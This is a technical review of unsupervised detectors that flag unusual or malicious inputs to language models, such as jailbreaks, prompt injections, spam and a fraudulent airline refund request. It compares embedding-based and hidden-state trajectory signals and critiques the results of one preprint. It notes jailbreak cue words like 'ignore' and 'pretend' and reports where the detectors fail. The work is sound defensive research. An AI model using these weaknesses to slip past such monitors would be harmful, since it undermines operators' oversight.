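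How much this helps depends on how badly reversed the score is. Suppose that ID and OOD radii follow bell curves of equal width, and measure each radius from the ID average, calling the result $u$ for an OOD text and $v$ for an ID text. The density score ranks the OOD text as more unusual when $|u|>|v|$, which happens when $u-v$ and $u+v$ have the same sign. For these curves the two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability $A$, the original AUROC. The new AUROC is therefore

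$$A_{\text{density}}=A^2+(1-A)^2.$$

With a density score, an AUROC of 0.10, like that of BGE-large embeddings on jailbreaks, would become 0.82. The radius's AUROC on hate speech would rise only from 0.444 to 0.506, because the two groups' radii overlap almost completely and few hateful tweets have a radius that is rare among normal ones. On spam, it would fall from 0.742 to 0.617, because a density score ignores direction, and the direction was correct there. Real radii won't follow these curves exactly, and a density score does even worse if the OOD radii are also more tightly bunched. The calculation still suggests that density scores suit strong reversals but help little with the weak ones in trajectory data.

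Estimating the density of all nine features together would keep more information than estimating the density of the radius alone. However, if the estimate is a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the radius uses, density always falls as the radius grows, so it ranks inputs exactly as the radius does. This connects the reversal to an older finding about images. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models can assign a higher likelihood to OOD images than to ID ones, and they examined location, variance and curvature as causes. Later researchers also proposed background statistics and image complexity.

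Image detectors based on Mahalanobis distance also rank some inputs backwards, but for a different reason. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the problem to the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were normal or not. Plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to flag, often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. The detector failed on 10 of 17 such simple test distributions. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them.

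The fix is to divide each vector by its own length before fitting the distance, so that only its direction counts. SwinV2-B then passed all 17 simple tests. On NINCO, a more demanding set of OOD images, the share that the detector missed while accepting 95% of normal images fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over 44 models and five OOD datasets, the miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalisation did not help three models, but two of these had been trained with a scheme that already gave them well-behaved vector lengths, so there was little to correct.

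Dividing by the full length is one setting of a more general rule. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also working with images, use

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

A vector of length 100 keeps that length at $\beta=0$, shrinks to 10 at $\beta=0.5$ and to 1 at $\beta=1$. The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which makes long vectors longer.

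Their method for choosing $\beta$ uses only normal images, as the airline would need. For each value, they estimate how many directions the data vary in locally and how steeply the variance falls from the most to the least variable direction, then multiply the two. They pick the $\beta$ where this product has its most pronounced peak or trough. Which of the two it is depends on the model, so the rule looks more like a useful recipe than a settled principle. Over twelve models, the average miss rate was 37.2% with the original vectors, 36.0% with unit-length vectors and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$.

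Janiak and colleagues also found that a large average gap between normal and OOD images does not guarantee good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 image model had larger gaps than another along many directions but detected OOD images no better. This agrees with Saghir's result on Civil Comments, where correcting the mean squared distance left the ranking below chance.

Neither repair is easy to apply to the trajectory radius. Its nine features are already centred on the reference mean, so the length of the feature vector is closely related to the distance the score is meant to measure. In the line example, dividing every position by its own size turns all eight texts into −1 or 1, all at distance 1 from the mean. The ranking is no longer backwards, but only because every text now has the same score, which makes the AUROC 0.5. Normalising the model's hidden states before computing the features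 would avoid this, but it wouldn't change at least the five features built from cosines between layers, since a cosine already ignores length.

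## Which signal does better on which task?

The two-pathway hypothesis predicts a crossover, with embedding-based signals ahead on some tasks and processing-based signals ahead on others. The first version of Saghir's preprint reported such a crossover. It compared the trajectory radius with the k-NN distance between endpoint embeddings on six tasks: the four main ones, a news-topic task built from AGNews, and a second set of jailbreaks. However, it reported the radius's results in whichever direction scored better. Fixing the direction removes the radius's lead on one task and leaves no useful detector on another.

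All the figures below are AUROCs after length matching, for the four main tasks.

| Task | Radius, first version | Endpoint k-NN, first version | Radius, fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.850 | 0.684 | 0.850 |
| HateSpeech | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.395 |
| ToxicChat | 0.580 | 0.659 | 0.420 |
| Spam | 0.848 | 0.939 | 0.848 |

The correction barely changes the results on jailbreaks. In the revision's six-task comparison, the radius scores 0.847 against 0.684 for k-NN, and on the second jailbreak set it scores 0.764 against 0.691.

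On hate speech, the radius no longer leads, because its 0.605 came from reversing a score of 0.395. The k-NN score of 0.530 is higher, though barely distinguishable from chance. The radius's lead also fit the hypothesis poorly. Hateful and ordinary tweets share less vocabulary (an overlap of 0.16) than the two groups in any of the other three tasks, so embeddings should have had the advantage. An appendix to the first version did report that embeddings won on hate speech, but it compared the radius with a separate 4-billion-parameter encoder, which scored 0.70.

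On ToxicChat, both signals score below chance (0.5), with 0.420 for the radius and 0.336 for k-NN, so the radius's higher score is hardly an advantage.

k-NN does better on spam in both versions, even though the first version classes spam as an adversarial task. Saghir attributed the exception to how much the layers strengthen the signal. k-NN is enough when they strengthen it a lot, as with spam, but the trajectory adds information that the endpoint misses when they strengthen it moderately, as with jailbreaks. This may be true, but operators can find out how much the layers strengthen a signal only by testing on labelled examples, so they can't use the rule to predict which signal will do better.

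### Energy scores and perplexity

A detector can also use the model's output. To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The energy of the logits $z_1,\dots,z_V$ is

$$E=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{V}\exp(z_i),$$

and by the usual convention a higher energy means a more unusual input. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −5.02, while three logits of 2 give about −3.10. The second case, in which the model favours no token, counts as more unusual.

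The first version reported an AUROC of 0.225 for energy on jailbreaks and concluded that output-based scores fail there. That conclusion was wrong because the score's direction was reversed. With the direction corrected, the AUROC is 1 − 0.225 = 0.775.

Energy therefore does better than endpoint k-NN on jailbreaks and comes within about 0.07 of the radius. Because a model computes its logits from its final-layer hidden states, a good part of the jailbreak signal is available at the end of the network, in a form that the distance between averaged vectors doesn't capture. Comparing the radius only with k-NN overstates how much detection depends on the path through the layers.

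Perplexity is less dependable. The first version's jailbreaks had a higher average perplexity than normal prompts (42.1 compared with 28.3), meaning they were harder for the model to predict. Prompt injections, which insert instructions into text that a model has to process, had a lower average than their normal texts (256.2 compared with 463.9). A detector that flags high perplexity would therefore tend to catch the jailbreaks and miss the injections. Neither difference is large (about 0.36 and 0.20 standard deviations). Changes of topic also lowered perplexity, slightly on AGNews and by about a quarter on newsgroup posts.

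### The comparison on held-out texts

Saghir also compared the two signals on texts not used to choose the features. On these texts, the radius's AUROC on jailbreaks drops to 0.657 (95% interval 0.488 to 0.853), and endpoint k-NN gets 0.584.

The interval is wide because only 18 jailbreaks and 18 normal prompts remain after length matching. Moving one jailbreak from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/18, or about 0.056. The radius leads by 0.073, so moving two jailbreaks this way could erase the lead. The held-out data is compatible with either a large advantage for the trajectory or none.

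On spam, k-NN scores higher, 0.891 to 0.742, and the gap is wider than on the development data. On ToxicChat and hate speech, the radius stays below chance, so there is no trajectory advantage.

### How strong is the jailbreak result?

Only the jailbreak tasks still support the part of the hypothesis about processing-based signals, so that support depends on the quality of their data. The normal prompts and the jailbreaks come from different collections, so a score can separate them based on differences that have nothing to do with whether a prompt is an attack.

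These differences appear to be large. In one of the first version's experiments, a classifier trained on labelled data, using one feature from a larger pool, reached 0.872 on jailbreaks but only 0.517 on ToxicChat and 0.449 on hate speech.

Another sign comes from the model's attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each compute their own weights. Saghir examined the five heads most affected by jailbreaks. Directive words such as "ignore" and "pretend" received on average 3.8 times as much of these heads' attention in jailbreaks as in normal prompts, and words about prompting, such as "prompt" and "roleplay", received 8.1 times as much. Saghir interpreted this as a kind of vigilance in the heads. But a simple counter could find these words. If they cause the disturbance in the trajectory, the radius is partly detecting vocabulary, with more computation than a counter would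 need.

The second jailbreak set overlaps the first, so it can't count as an independent replication. On another collection, JailbreakHub, the radius scored 0.500, which is chance level.

The size of the advantage also depends on the model. The jailbreak AUROC of 0.850 is for Qwen3-0.6B, the model on which Saghir selected the nine features. In the first version, the AUROCs for four other models range from 0.696 for Gemma-3-1B to 0.787 for Qwen3-4B. These are still well above chance, but some of the advantage on Qwen3-0.6B probably comes from fitting the features to that model.

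Endpoint k-NN may be too weak a baseline as well. In an exploratory test on Qwen3-4B, Saghir computed a hidden-state distance at ten depths. Its AUROC on jailbreaks was 0.86 at layer 20 but only 0.61 at layer 36, the last layer. The change in hidden state from layer 0 to layer 18 and the layer-18 hidden state alone both scored 0.83. The test did not control for length, so these scores may be inflated. Still, they give no reason to think that the change in hidden state is a better signal than the hidden state at a middle layer. A fairer comparison would test the radius against k-NN at a middle layer, with the layer chosen before anyone looked at the jailbreaks.

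In the ablation described earlier, removing both the attention and MLP features lowers the radius's AUROC on jailbreaks by 0.223. On their own, however, they average only 0.588 on jailbreaks, while the two features that describe the spread of tokens average 0.755. Removing them probably has such a large effect because the radius also responds to unusual combinations of features. When Saghir trained supervised classifiers on one group of features at a time, the attention and MLP group averaged 0.690 over the four main tasks, and the other groups averaged between 0.668 and 0.705. The two features are useful in combination, but these results only weakly support a separate attention pathway.

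### Topics and what users want

The evidence favors embeddings much more clearly when the OOD texts differ in topic or user intent. Saghir tested six such datasets, and endpoint k-NN beat the radius on all six. If the two signals were equally good, one of them would do better on all six about 3% of the time. On AGNews, the AUROC is 0.904 for k-NN and 0.681 for the radius.

The first half of the hypothesis predicts this result. Stories about a football match and an election contain different words, and an average of hidden states retains much of that difference, while the nine trajectory features discard nearly all of it. The radius still reaches 0.681, which suggests that news topics also differ in style or sentence structure.

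Scores that retain information about a text's content have the advantage, and processing-based signals can retain it too. Shaheen and Mendelson's transition detector did so on other AGNews splits.

Some embeddings miss some changes of topic. In the exploratory test on Qwen3-4B, the hidden-state distance scored between 0.45 and 0.51 on newsgroup topics at all ten depths, while MiniLM scored 0.83 on a newsgroup task.

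The intent results don't support the hypothesis that embeddings should handle topic and processing should handle intent. Banking77 is a collection of online-banking questions sorted by what the customer wants. "My new card hasn't arrived" and "My new card doesn't work" belong to different classes but use almost the same words. If intent emerged mainly in the processing, the trajectory radius should score higher than k-NN here, but it scores 0.529 and k-NN scores 0.573. Both scores are so close to chance, though, that they reflect a failure of both signals more than an advantage for embeddings.

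In datasets like Banking77, "intent" means the task a user wants done, which the message normally states. Discussions of jailbreaks and fraud use the word for the purpose behind a request, which the writer may have good reason to hide. The airline's thief and the honest son both want a mother's refund sent to another card, so a perfect classifier of task intent would put them in the same class.

So k-NN's lead on the intent datasets refutes only the broader claim that detecting every kind of intent calls for processing-based signals. It doesn't suggest that embeddings would detect the thief or prove that trajectories would miss him.

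Embeddings can easily detect some changes of task intent because the subject changes too. In the first version, MiniLM scored 0.81 at separating supported requests to an assistant from out-of-scope ones, while attention entropy scored 0.53. Even so, a detector set to catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests would have flagged 75% of the supported ones.

### Independent benchmarks

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest independent comparison. It turns eight labelled text collections into detection tasks by treating one class in each as OOD, and compares 19 methods trained on 70% of the normal texts. Sixteen pair an encoder, either BERT or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with a general-purpose anomaly score. The other three work end-to-end from the raw text. The table gives the best AUROC in each group.

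| Dataset | OOD class | Best embedding method | Best end-to-end method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | World news | 0.923 | 0.812 |
| BBCNews | Entertainment | 0.973 | 0.931 |
| N24News | Food | 0.832 | 0.807 |
| Emotion | Fear | 0.933 | 0.629 |
| YelpReview | Negative reviews | 0.945 | 0.609 |
| MovieReview | Negative reviews | 0.737 | 0.529 |
| EmailSpam | Spam | 0.934 | 0.970 |
| SMSSpam | Spam | 0.786 | 0.940 |

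Embeddings do better on all three news collections, which agrees with Saghir's topic results. They also do better when the subject stays the same and only the writer's feelings change, as with fearful messages and negative reviews, so they can detect more than topic. Their scores vary a lot even when the change is nominally the same, with 0.945 for negative Yelp reviews and 0.737 for negative film reviews.

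DATE performs best on both spam collections. It is an end-to-end method that trains a transformer on normal texts with tasks such as spotting replaced words. The two-pathway hypothesis would predict that embeddings do better here, because spam is full of telltale words and numbers. DATE scores a text token by token, which may help when a single vector for the whole message would obscure a few strange tokens.

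Li and colleagues suggest instead that DATE does better on short texts with high lexical burstiness, their measure of how strongly particular words mark a dataset's anomalies. Their own data fits this poorly. Embeddings beat DATE by 0.30 on the Emotion collection, which has the shortest texts and highest burstiness of the eight datasets, while DATE beats embeddings on email spam, which has long texts and low burstiness.

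The choice of encoder and anomaly score often matters more than the choice between embedding-based and processing-based signals. On the Emotion collection, LUNAR, a score that learns from distances between neighbouring texts, gets 0.933 with OpenAI's embeddings and 0.519 with BERT's. On SMS spam, the eight anomaly scores applied to OpenAI's embeddings get between 0.349 and 0.786. Saghir's endpoint k-NN reached 0.939 on the same collection, but with a different model, a smaller reference set and length matching.

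Some of the benchmark's individual entries call for caution. Li and colleagues report both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged texts that are really OOD as the threshold falls. For ECOD with OpenAI's embeddings on Yelp, they report an AUROC of 0.598 and a precision-recall area of 0.864. With about five normal texts for every OOD text, the area can be at most about 0.65 when AUROC is 0.598, so one of the two figures must be wrong or use a different definition. The comparison between embeddings and end-to-end methods doesn't depend on this entry.

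The benchmark includes no trajectory scores, so its results don't show whether these scores would beat embeddings on any of its tasks. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026) extends the comparison to ten collections and to embeddings from newer models, including Qwen and Llama. Its baselines are again end-to-end methods, single embeddings and combinations of embeddings, and none of them tracks hidden states through the layers.

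Evidence on trajectories in larger models comes mostly from detectors trained with labels. HERALD gained little from the path beyond its final projection. However, Mohammad and Bayazıt report that it lost less accuracy than its two baselines when trained on one safety dataset and tested on another. Saghir's results with the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, don't suggest that trajectory features improve with scale. A labelled classifier on the nine features averaged 0.754 with that model, compared with 0.797 with Qwen3-0.6B, and its average was the lowest of six models.

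### A benchmark that could separate the explanations

All of these datasets change several things at once. Jailbreaks, for example, differ from normal prompts in vocabulary, format, length and purpose. Tests of embeddings have the same problem. T3 reaches an AUROC of 0.995 on violations of coding policies, but Ganguly and colleagues compare these violations with general-purpose instructions, so much of the score could come from detecting that the text is about programming.

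A benchmark that could test the hypothesis would start from ordinary messages and change one property at a time. For the airline, one set might look like this:

| Change | Message |
|---|---|
| None | Please refund my cancelled flight to the card I paid with. |
| Vocabulary | Kindly remit the fare for my scrubbed flight to the card I used. |
| Topic | Please refund my cancelled gym class to the card I paid with. |
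| Structure | To the card I paid with, my cancelled flight, please refund. |
| Intent, harmless version | Refund my mother's flight to my card. She will email you to agree. |
| Intent, suspicious version | Refund my mother's flight to my card. Don't email her to agree. |

The last two messages are requests for the same refund in nearly the same words, but only the second is an attempt to keep the mother from finding out. The test should include the harmless version among the normal messages, because otherwise a detector could succeed by flagging everyone who mentions a mother.

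The same people would write all the versions, so that no group has its own source or format, and the versions would have similar lengths. Each detector would learn from a separate set of normal messages, with its direction fixed in advance. This would test the two-pathway hypothesis, which predicts that embeddings will do better on the vocabulary and topic rows, and trajectories on the structure and suspicious-intent rows.

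The comparison would need several baselines from the same model, including energy and k-NN at a middle layer, and a separate encoder. It would also need a detector that learns the usual word counts from normal messages. If that detector did as well as the radius on the intent row, the change of intent would also have changed the vocabulary.

Parts of this design already exist. Wang, Wei and colleagues kept the structure of harmful prompts but made their content harmless, and Rizwan and colleagues paired texts that share words but differ in meaning. Neither group used its texts to compare embeddings with trajectories in a detector that learns only from normal examples.

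The benchmark would need to be much larger than Saghir's held-out jailbreak set. With $n$ texts in each group, the AUROC of an uninformative score typically differs from 0.5 by about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. This is about 0.10 for 18 texts and 0.02 for 400, so detecting differences of the size reported here would require several hundred messages per row.

The intent row would also need human readers to agree, from the message alone, on which version is suspicious.

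## Can the two signals be combined, and what do they cost to run?

An operator can compromise between using one vector from the last layer and using a few numbers about the whole path by measuring an ordinary embedding distance after every layer and judging the list of distances as a whole. The suspicious refund request in the earlier four-layer example had distances of 3, 8, 2 and 5. Suppose normal messages average 3, 4, 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1 at each layer. The suspicious message is then four standard deviations above the average at the second layer and two below it at the third, so its list as a whole is very unusual.

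### Scoring every layer

*Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a detector that needs no OOD texts and works with text classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa. The method computes the list of distances for every normal training text. A general-purpose anomaly detector learns what these lists usually look like and scores new ones.

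The list combines both signals, since each number is an embedding distance and the pattern across layers is a processing-based signal. TV-Score misses texts that stay equally far from normal at every layer, but a detector fitted to lists from normal texts would flag them.

The table gives average AUROCs over more than 180 pairs of datasets in four languages. An isolation forest measures how many random splits of the data it takes to separate a list from the normal ones. IRW (integrated rank-weighted) depth projects the data onto many random directions and measures how close a point falls to the middle. IRW depth can be used to measure the distance at each layer, to score the whole list, or both.

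| Distance at each layer | Last layer only | Plain average of layers | Isolation forest on the list | IRW depth on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Cosine, nearest training text | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| IRW depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The 0.99 score is slightly better than that of an oracle that picks the best single layer for each task. But it is the best of 15 pairings of a distance with a fitted judge on the same benchmark, and the same judge makes Mahalanobis distance worse. The isolation forest looks safer because it improves all three distances.

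Plain averaging across layers seriously degrades detection with Mahalanobis distance but not with cosine similarity. A likely reason is that Mahalanobis distances can be far larger at one layer than at another, so a single layer can dominate the average, while cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1 at every layer.

A developer who copies the cosine version should compare each normal text only with the other normal texts. Otherwise each text's nearest neighbour is itself, with a similarity of exactly 1 at every layer, and all the normal texts get identical lists of similarities. The paper's formulas don't make this restriction explicit.

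The OOD texts in this benchmark come from different datasets than the normal texts, so they usually differ in subject or genre. The results give little evidence of how well the signals would detect a fraudulent request written in ordinary refund vocabulary.

### Training or selecting the layers

Scoring twelve layers separately takes twelve distance computations, and neighbouring layers often repeat the same information. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems during training. Its method, LaCL, compresses the average hidden state at each of BERT's 12 layers to 64 numbers and joins the results into one vector of 768. Training pulls texts with the same intent label together and pushes other texts apart. It also penalises adjacent layers when the same coordinate in both is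 too strongly correlated, to encourage them to hold different information. The detector needs only one score, the cosine similarity to the nearest training text.

Tests of LaCL used requests to assistants, including those in CLINC150. With half of that dataset's intents held out as OOD, LaCL missed 26.6% of the new intents when 95% of normal requests passed, compared with 39.0% for a standard BERT classifier. Its AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.921 for BERT. Contrastive training probably accounts for much of the improvement, because another contrastive method, MirrorBERT, reached 0.938 with a single representation.

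Cho and colleagues also summed the scores from the separate layers of the standard classifier. On Banking77, this raised the AUROC of cosine similarity from 0.886 to 0.906 but lowered that of Mahalanobis distance from 0.886 to 0.872. Darrin and colleagues later found the same pattern.

Both of these text studies used BERT-era classifiers. The more recent work on selecting layers concerns images. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) mainly studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At each layer, they measured how confidently the model matched an image to one of the normal class names, then averaged this confidence over a few layers, always including the last.

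To choose the layers, they score unlabelled normal images with each combination, sort the scores into a histogram and pick the combination with the lowest entropy. This rule favours tightly bunched scores, since an even split between two bins has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Low entropy is only a rough guide to detection, because a combination that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but detect nothing.

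With ImageNet photographs as the reference and one version of CLIP, the average share of OOD images missed fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, compared with 33.1% for the best competing method. But on SUN, a collection of scenes, the miss rate rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Combining three to six layers worked best, and the best combination depended on the reference dataset. Image classifiers trained with labels barely benefited.

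Darrin and colleagues found that the last layer was rarely the best one for text, while Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that it usually was for images. An airline therefore shouldn't copy its choice of layers from a vision paper.

### Adding an embedding score to a trajectory score

A more direct way to combine the two signals is fusion, which adds an embedding score to a trajectory score. The two scores have different units, so the developer first standardises each one, subtracting its average on normal texts and dividing by its standard deviation there. If $a$ and $b$ are the standardised scores and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1, the fused score is

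$$s=wa+(1-w)b.$$

Suppose normal messages have an average embedding distance of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and an average trajectory radius of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A message with a distance of 14 and a radius of 3.5 has standardised scores of 2 and 1. Averaging them with equal weights gives a fused score of 1.5.

Combining two scores helps most when they misclassify different inputs. For example, if two scores follow bell curves of equal width and each has an AUROC of 0.76, their sum has an AUROC of 0.84 when they are independent within both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution groups. If they carry the same information, the sum stays at 0.76. If one ranks inputs in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of 0.24, the sum falls to 0.5.

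The first version of Saghir's preprint fixed the weight at 0.4 and reported that fusion raised the average AUROC from 0.721 to 0.730. This is weak evidence that the signals complement each other, because the 0.721 uses whichever direction of the radius works better for each task. A developer without labels couldn't make that choice, and on ToxicChat and hate speech would be adding a score with the wrong sign.

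The gain is also small even in the first version's own results. Using the better of the radius and endpoint k-NN on each task would have averaged 0.763, although that choice also needs labels. The first version presented the fused score of 0.596 on hate speech as a gain, but the radius alone scored 0.605.

### What each detector needs

The airline's first constraint is access to the model's hidden states. If it rents a language model through a service that returns only text, it can't compute hidden-state scores. It could run a small open model alongside and score that one instead, but the detector would then measure how the small model processes a message, not how the rented one does.

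In the table, the host model is the language model that answers customers.

| Detector | What it uses | Data for fitting | Harmful labels | Extra model | If the host model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN with a separate encoder | Text | Normal texts | No | One encoder | No refit |
| T3 | Text | About 40,000 safe prompts | No | Three encoders | No refit |
| Layer-score aggregation | Hidden states, every layer | Normal texts with class labels | No | None | Refit |
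| LaCL | Hidden states, every layer | Normal texts with class labels | No | Small compression network | Retrain |
| Trajectory radius | Hidden states, attention and MLP outputs, every layer | 200–250 normal texts | Not for fitting | None | Refit |
| HERALD | Last token's hidden state, every layer | Harmful and safe prompts | Yes | Small classifier | Relearn directions |
| Guard model | Text | None from the operator | In the developer's training data | Second language model | No refit |

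The separate encoders have an underrated advantage in the last column. A new version of the host model changes its hidden states, so every detector fitted to the old ones needs refitting and retesting. An encoder stays the same until the airline replaces it. (All of these detectors may still need new data when customers start writing about different things.)

T3's three encoders take up memory and computing time. Ganguly and colleagues built a version of T3 into vLLM, a program for serving language models. It checks the output every 20 tokens as the model generates it. They report that this adds less than 6% overhead on a workload of 5,000 prompts, partly because the checks run at the same time as generation on the same graphics processor. The overhead may differ on a busier processor.

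HERALD adds little memory or computation. For a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it stores 32 directions at two bytes per number, or 262 KB, while a guard model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB. Mohammad and Bayazıt estimate that HERALD adds about 262,000 operations to the roughly 100 billion that the model needs to process a 100-token prompt, or 2.6 parts in a million. The 100 billion figure looks too low. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 trillion, which would make HERALD's share even smaller.

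These figures leave out the host model's forward pass over the prompt, which HERALD needs before it can score anything. That pass adds no computation if the model was going to answer anyway. But HERALD requires it even for prompts that turn out to be harmful, which a separate encoder can reject before the host model starts. If the airline has to run an open model only to obtain hidden states, the forward pass becomes the largest part of the detector's computation.

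The trajectory radius needs the hidden states of nearly all tokens, not only the last. For a 512-token message in the same 32-layer model, these would take up about 134 MB at two bytes per number. A program can avoid storing them all, because the nine features compare only adjacent layers or summarise one layer at a time. Saghir's held-out test of about 1,500 texts with the small Qwen3-0.6B model took 166 seconds on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

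Layer-score aggregation can require a lot of computation and memory when there are many classes. With Mahalanobis distance, 12 layers and 150 classes, it needs 1,800 distances for each text. If every class has its own covariance matrix at every layer, the matrices for a 768-dimensional hidden state take up about 4 GB. The cosine version avoids this because it doesn't treat the classes separately.

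### How many alarms are correct?

The time people spend on false alarms may cost more than running the detector. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. At two minutes per alarm, the airline's staff would spend almost 20 hours checking all 590.

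In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. HERALD's false positive rate on everyday instructions was about three to six times that.

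The airline could use two detectors and raise an alarm only when both flag a message. If each has the rates above and their errors are unrelated, the pair catches about 90 of the 100 harmful messages and raises 25 false alarms, so 78% of the alarms are correct. If the airline instead raises an alarm when either detector flags a message, it catches nearly all 100 harmful messages but raises 965 false alarms, so 9% of the alarms are correct.

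Real detectors are unlikely to do as well as the first pair, because both can flag the same harmless message. A long, upset message from a bereaved customer, for example, might have both an unusual embedding and an unusual trajectory. If both detectors flagged exactly the same harmless messages, requiring agreement would remove none of the 495 false alarms. A developer who wants to combine detectors should count how often their false alarms overlap, which requires only normal messages.

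The airline can also run the detectors in sequence. A low-compute score screens all 10,000 messages, and a guard model checks only the 590 flagged ones. This cuts the number of messages the guard model checks by 94%, but the sequence still misses the five harmful messages that the first score didn't flag.

### A test procedure

A developer can check whether a detector, fused or single, deserves a place in the airline's chat by working through these steps in order.

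1. Fix the reference set and the direction of the score before looking at any OOD results. The same goes for the layer, the features and any fusion weight. Keep some normal messages for setting the threshold and others for checking it. With only 200 messages for the check, a detector whose true false positive rate is 5% can easily appear to have a rate anywhere from 2% to 8%.

2. Score the same texts by token count alone. If the detector does no better than this baseline, its extra machinery has yet to earn its cost.

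3. Match the normal and OOD texts for length, and take both from the same source. Civil Comments meets the second condition because its toxic and harmless comments come from one collection. Saghir's jailbreak data doesn't meet it, and length matching can't correct for that.

4. Report each kind of shift separately. An average can hide a reversed ranking, as the trajectory radius's average did. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a similar warning for images, where results from intermediate layers may depend on whether the classes or only the appearance of the images has changed. For each shift, give the number of correct and false alarms expected at the chosen threshold as well as the AUROC.

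5. Freeze everything and confirm the result on unseen data, with a pass mark set in advance. Check for duplicates first. Saghir found that 194 jailbreaks in the second collection had exactly the same trajectory features as jailbreaks in the first, so they were almost certainly the same texts. The irony test is a better model. Before seeing any scores, Saghir required the ten-neighbour distance to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 and to beat the radius by at least 0.10. It reached 0.415 after length matching, and Saghir reported the failure without trying another score.
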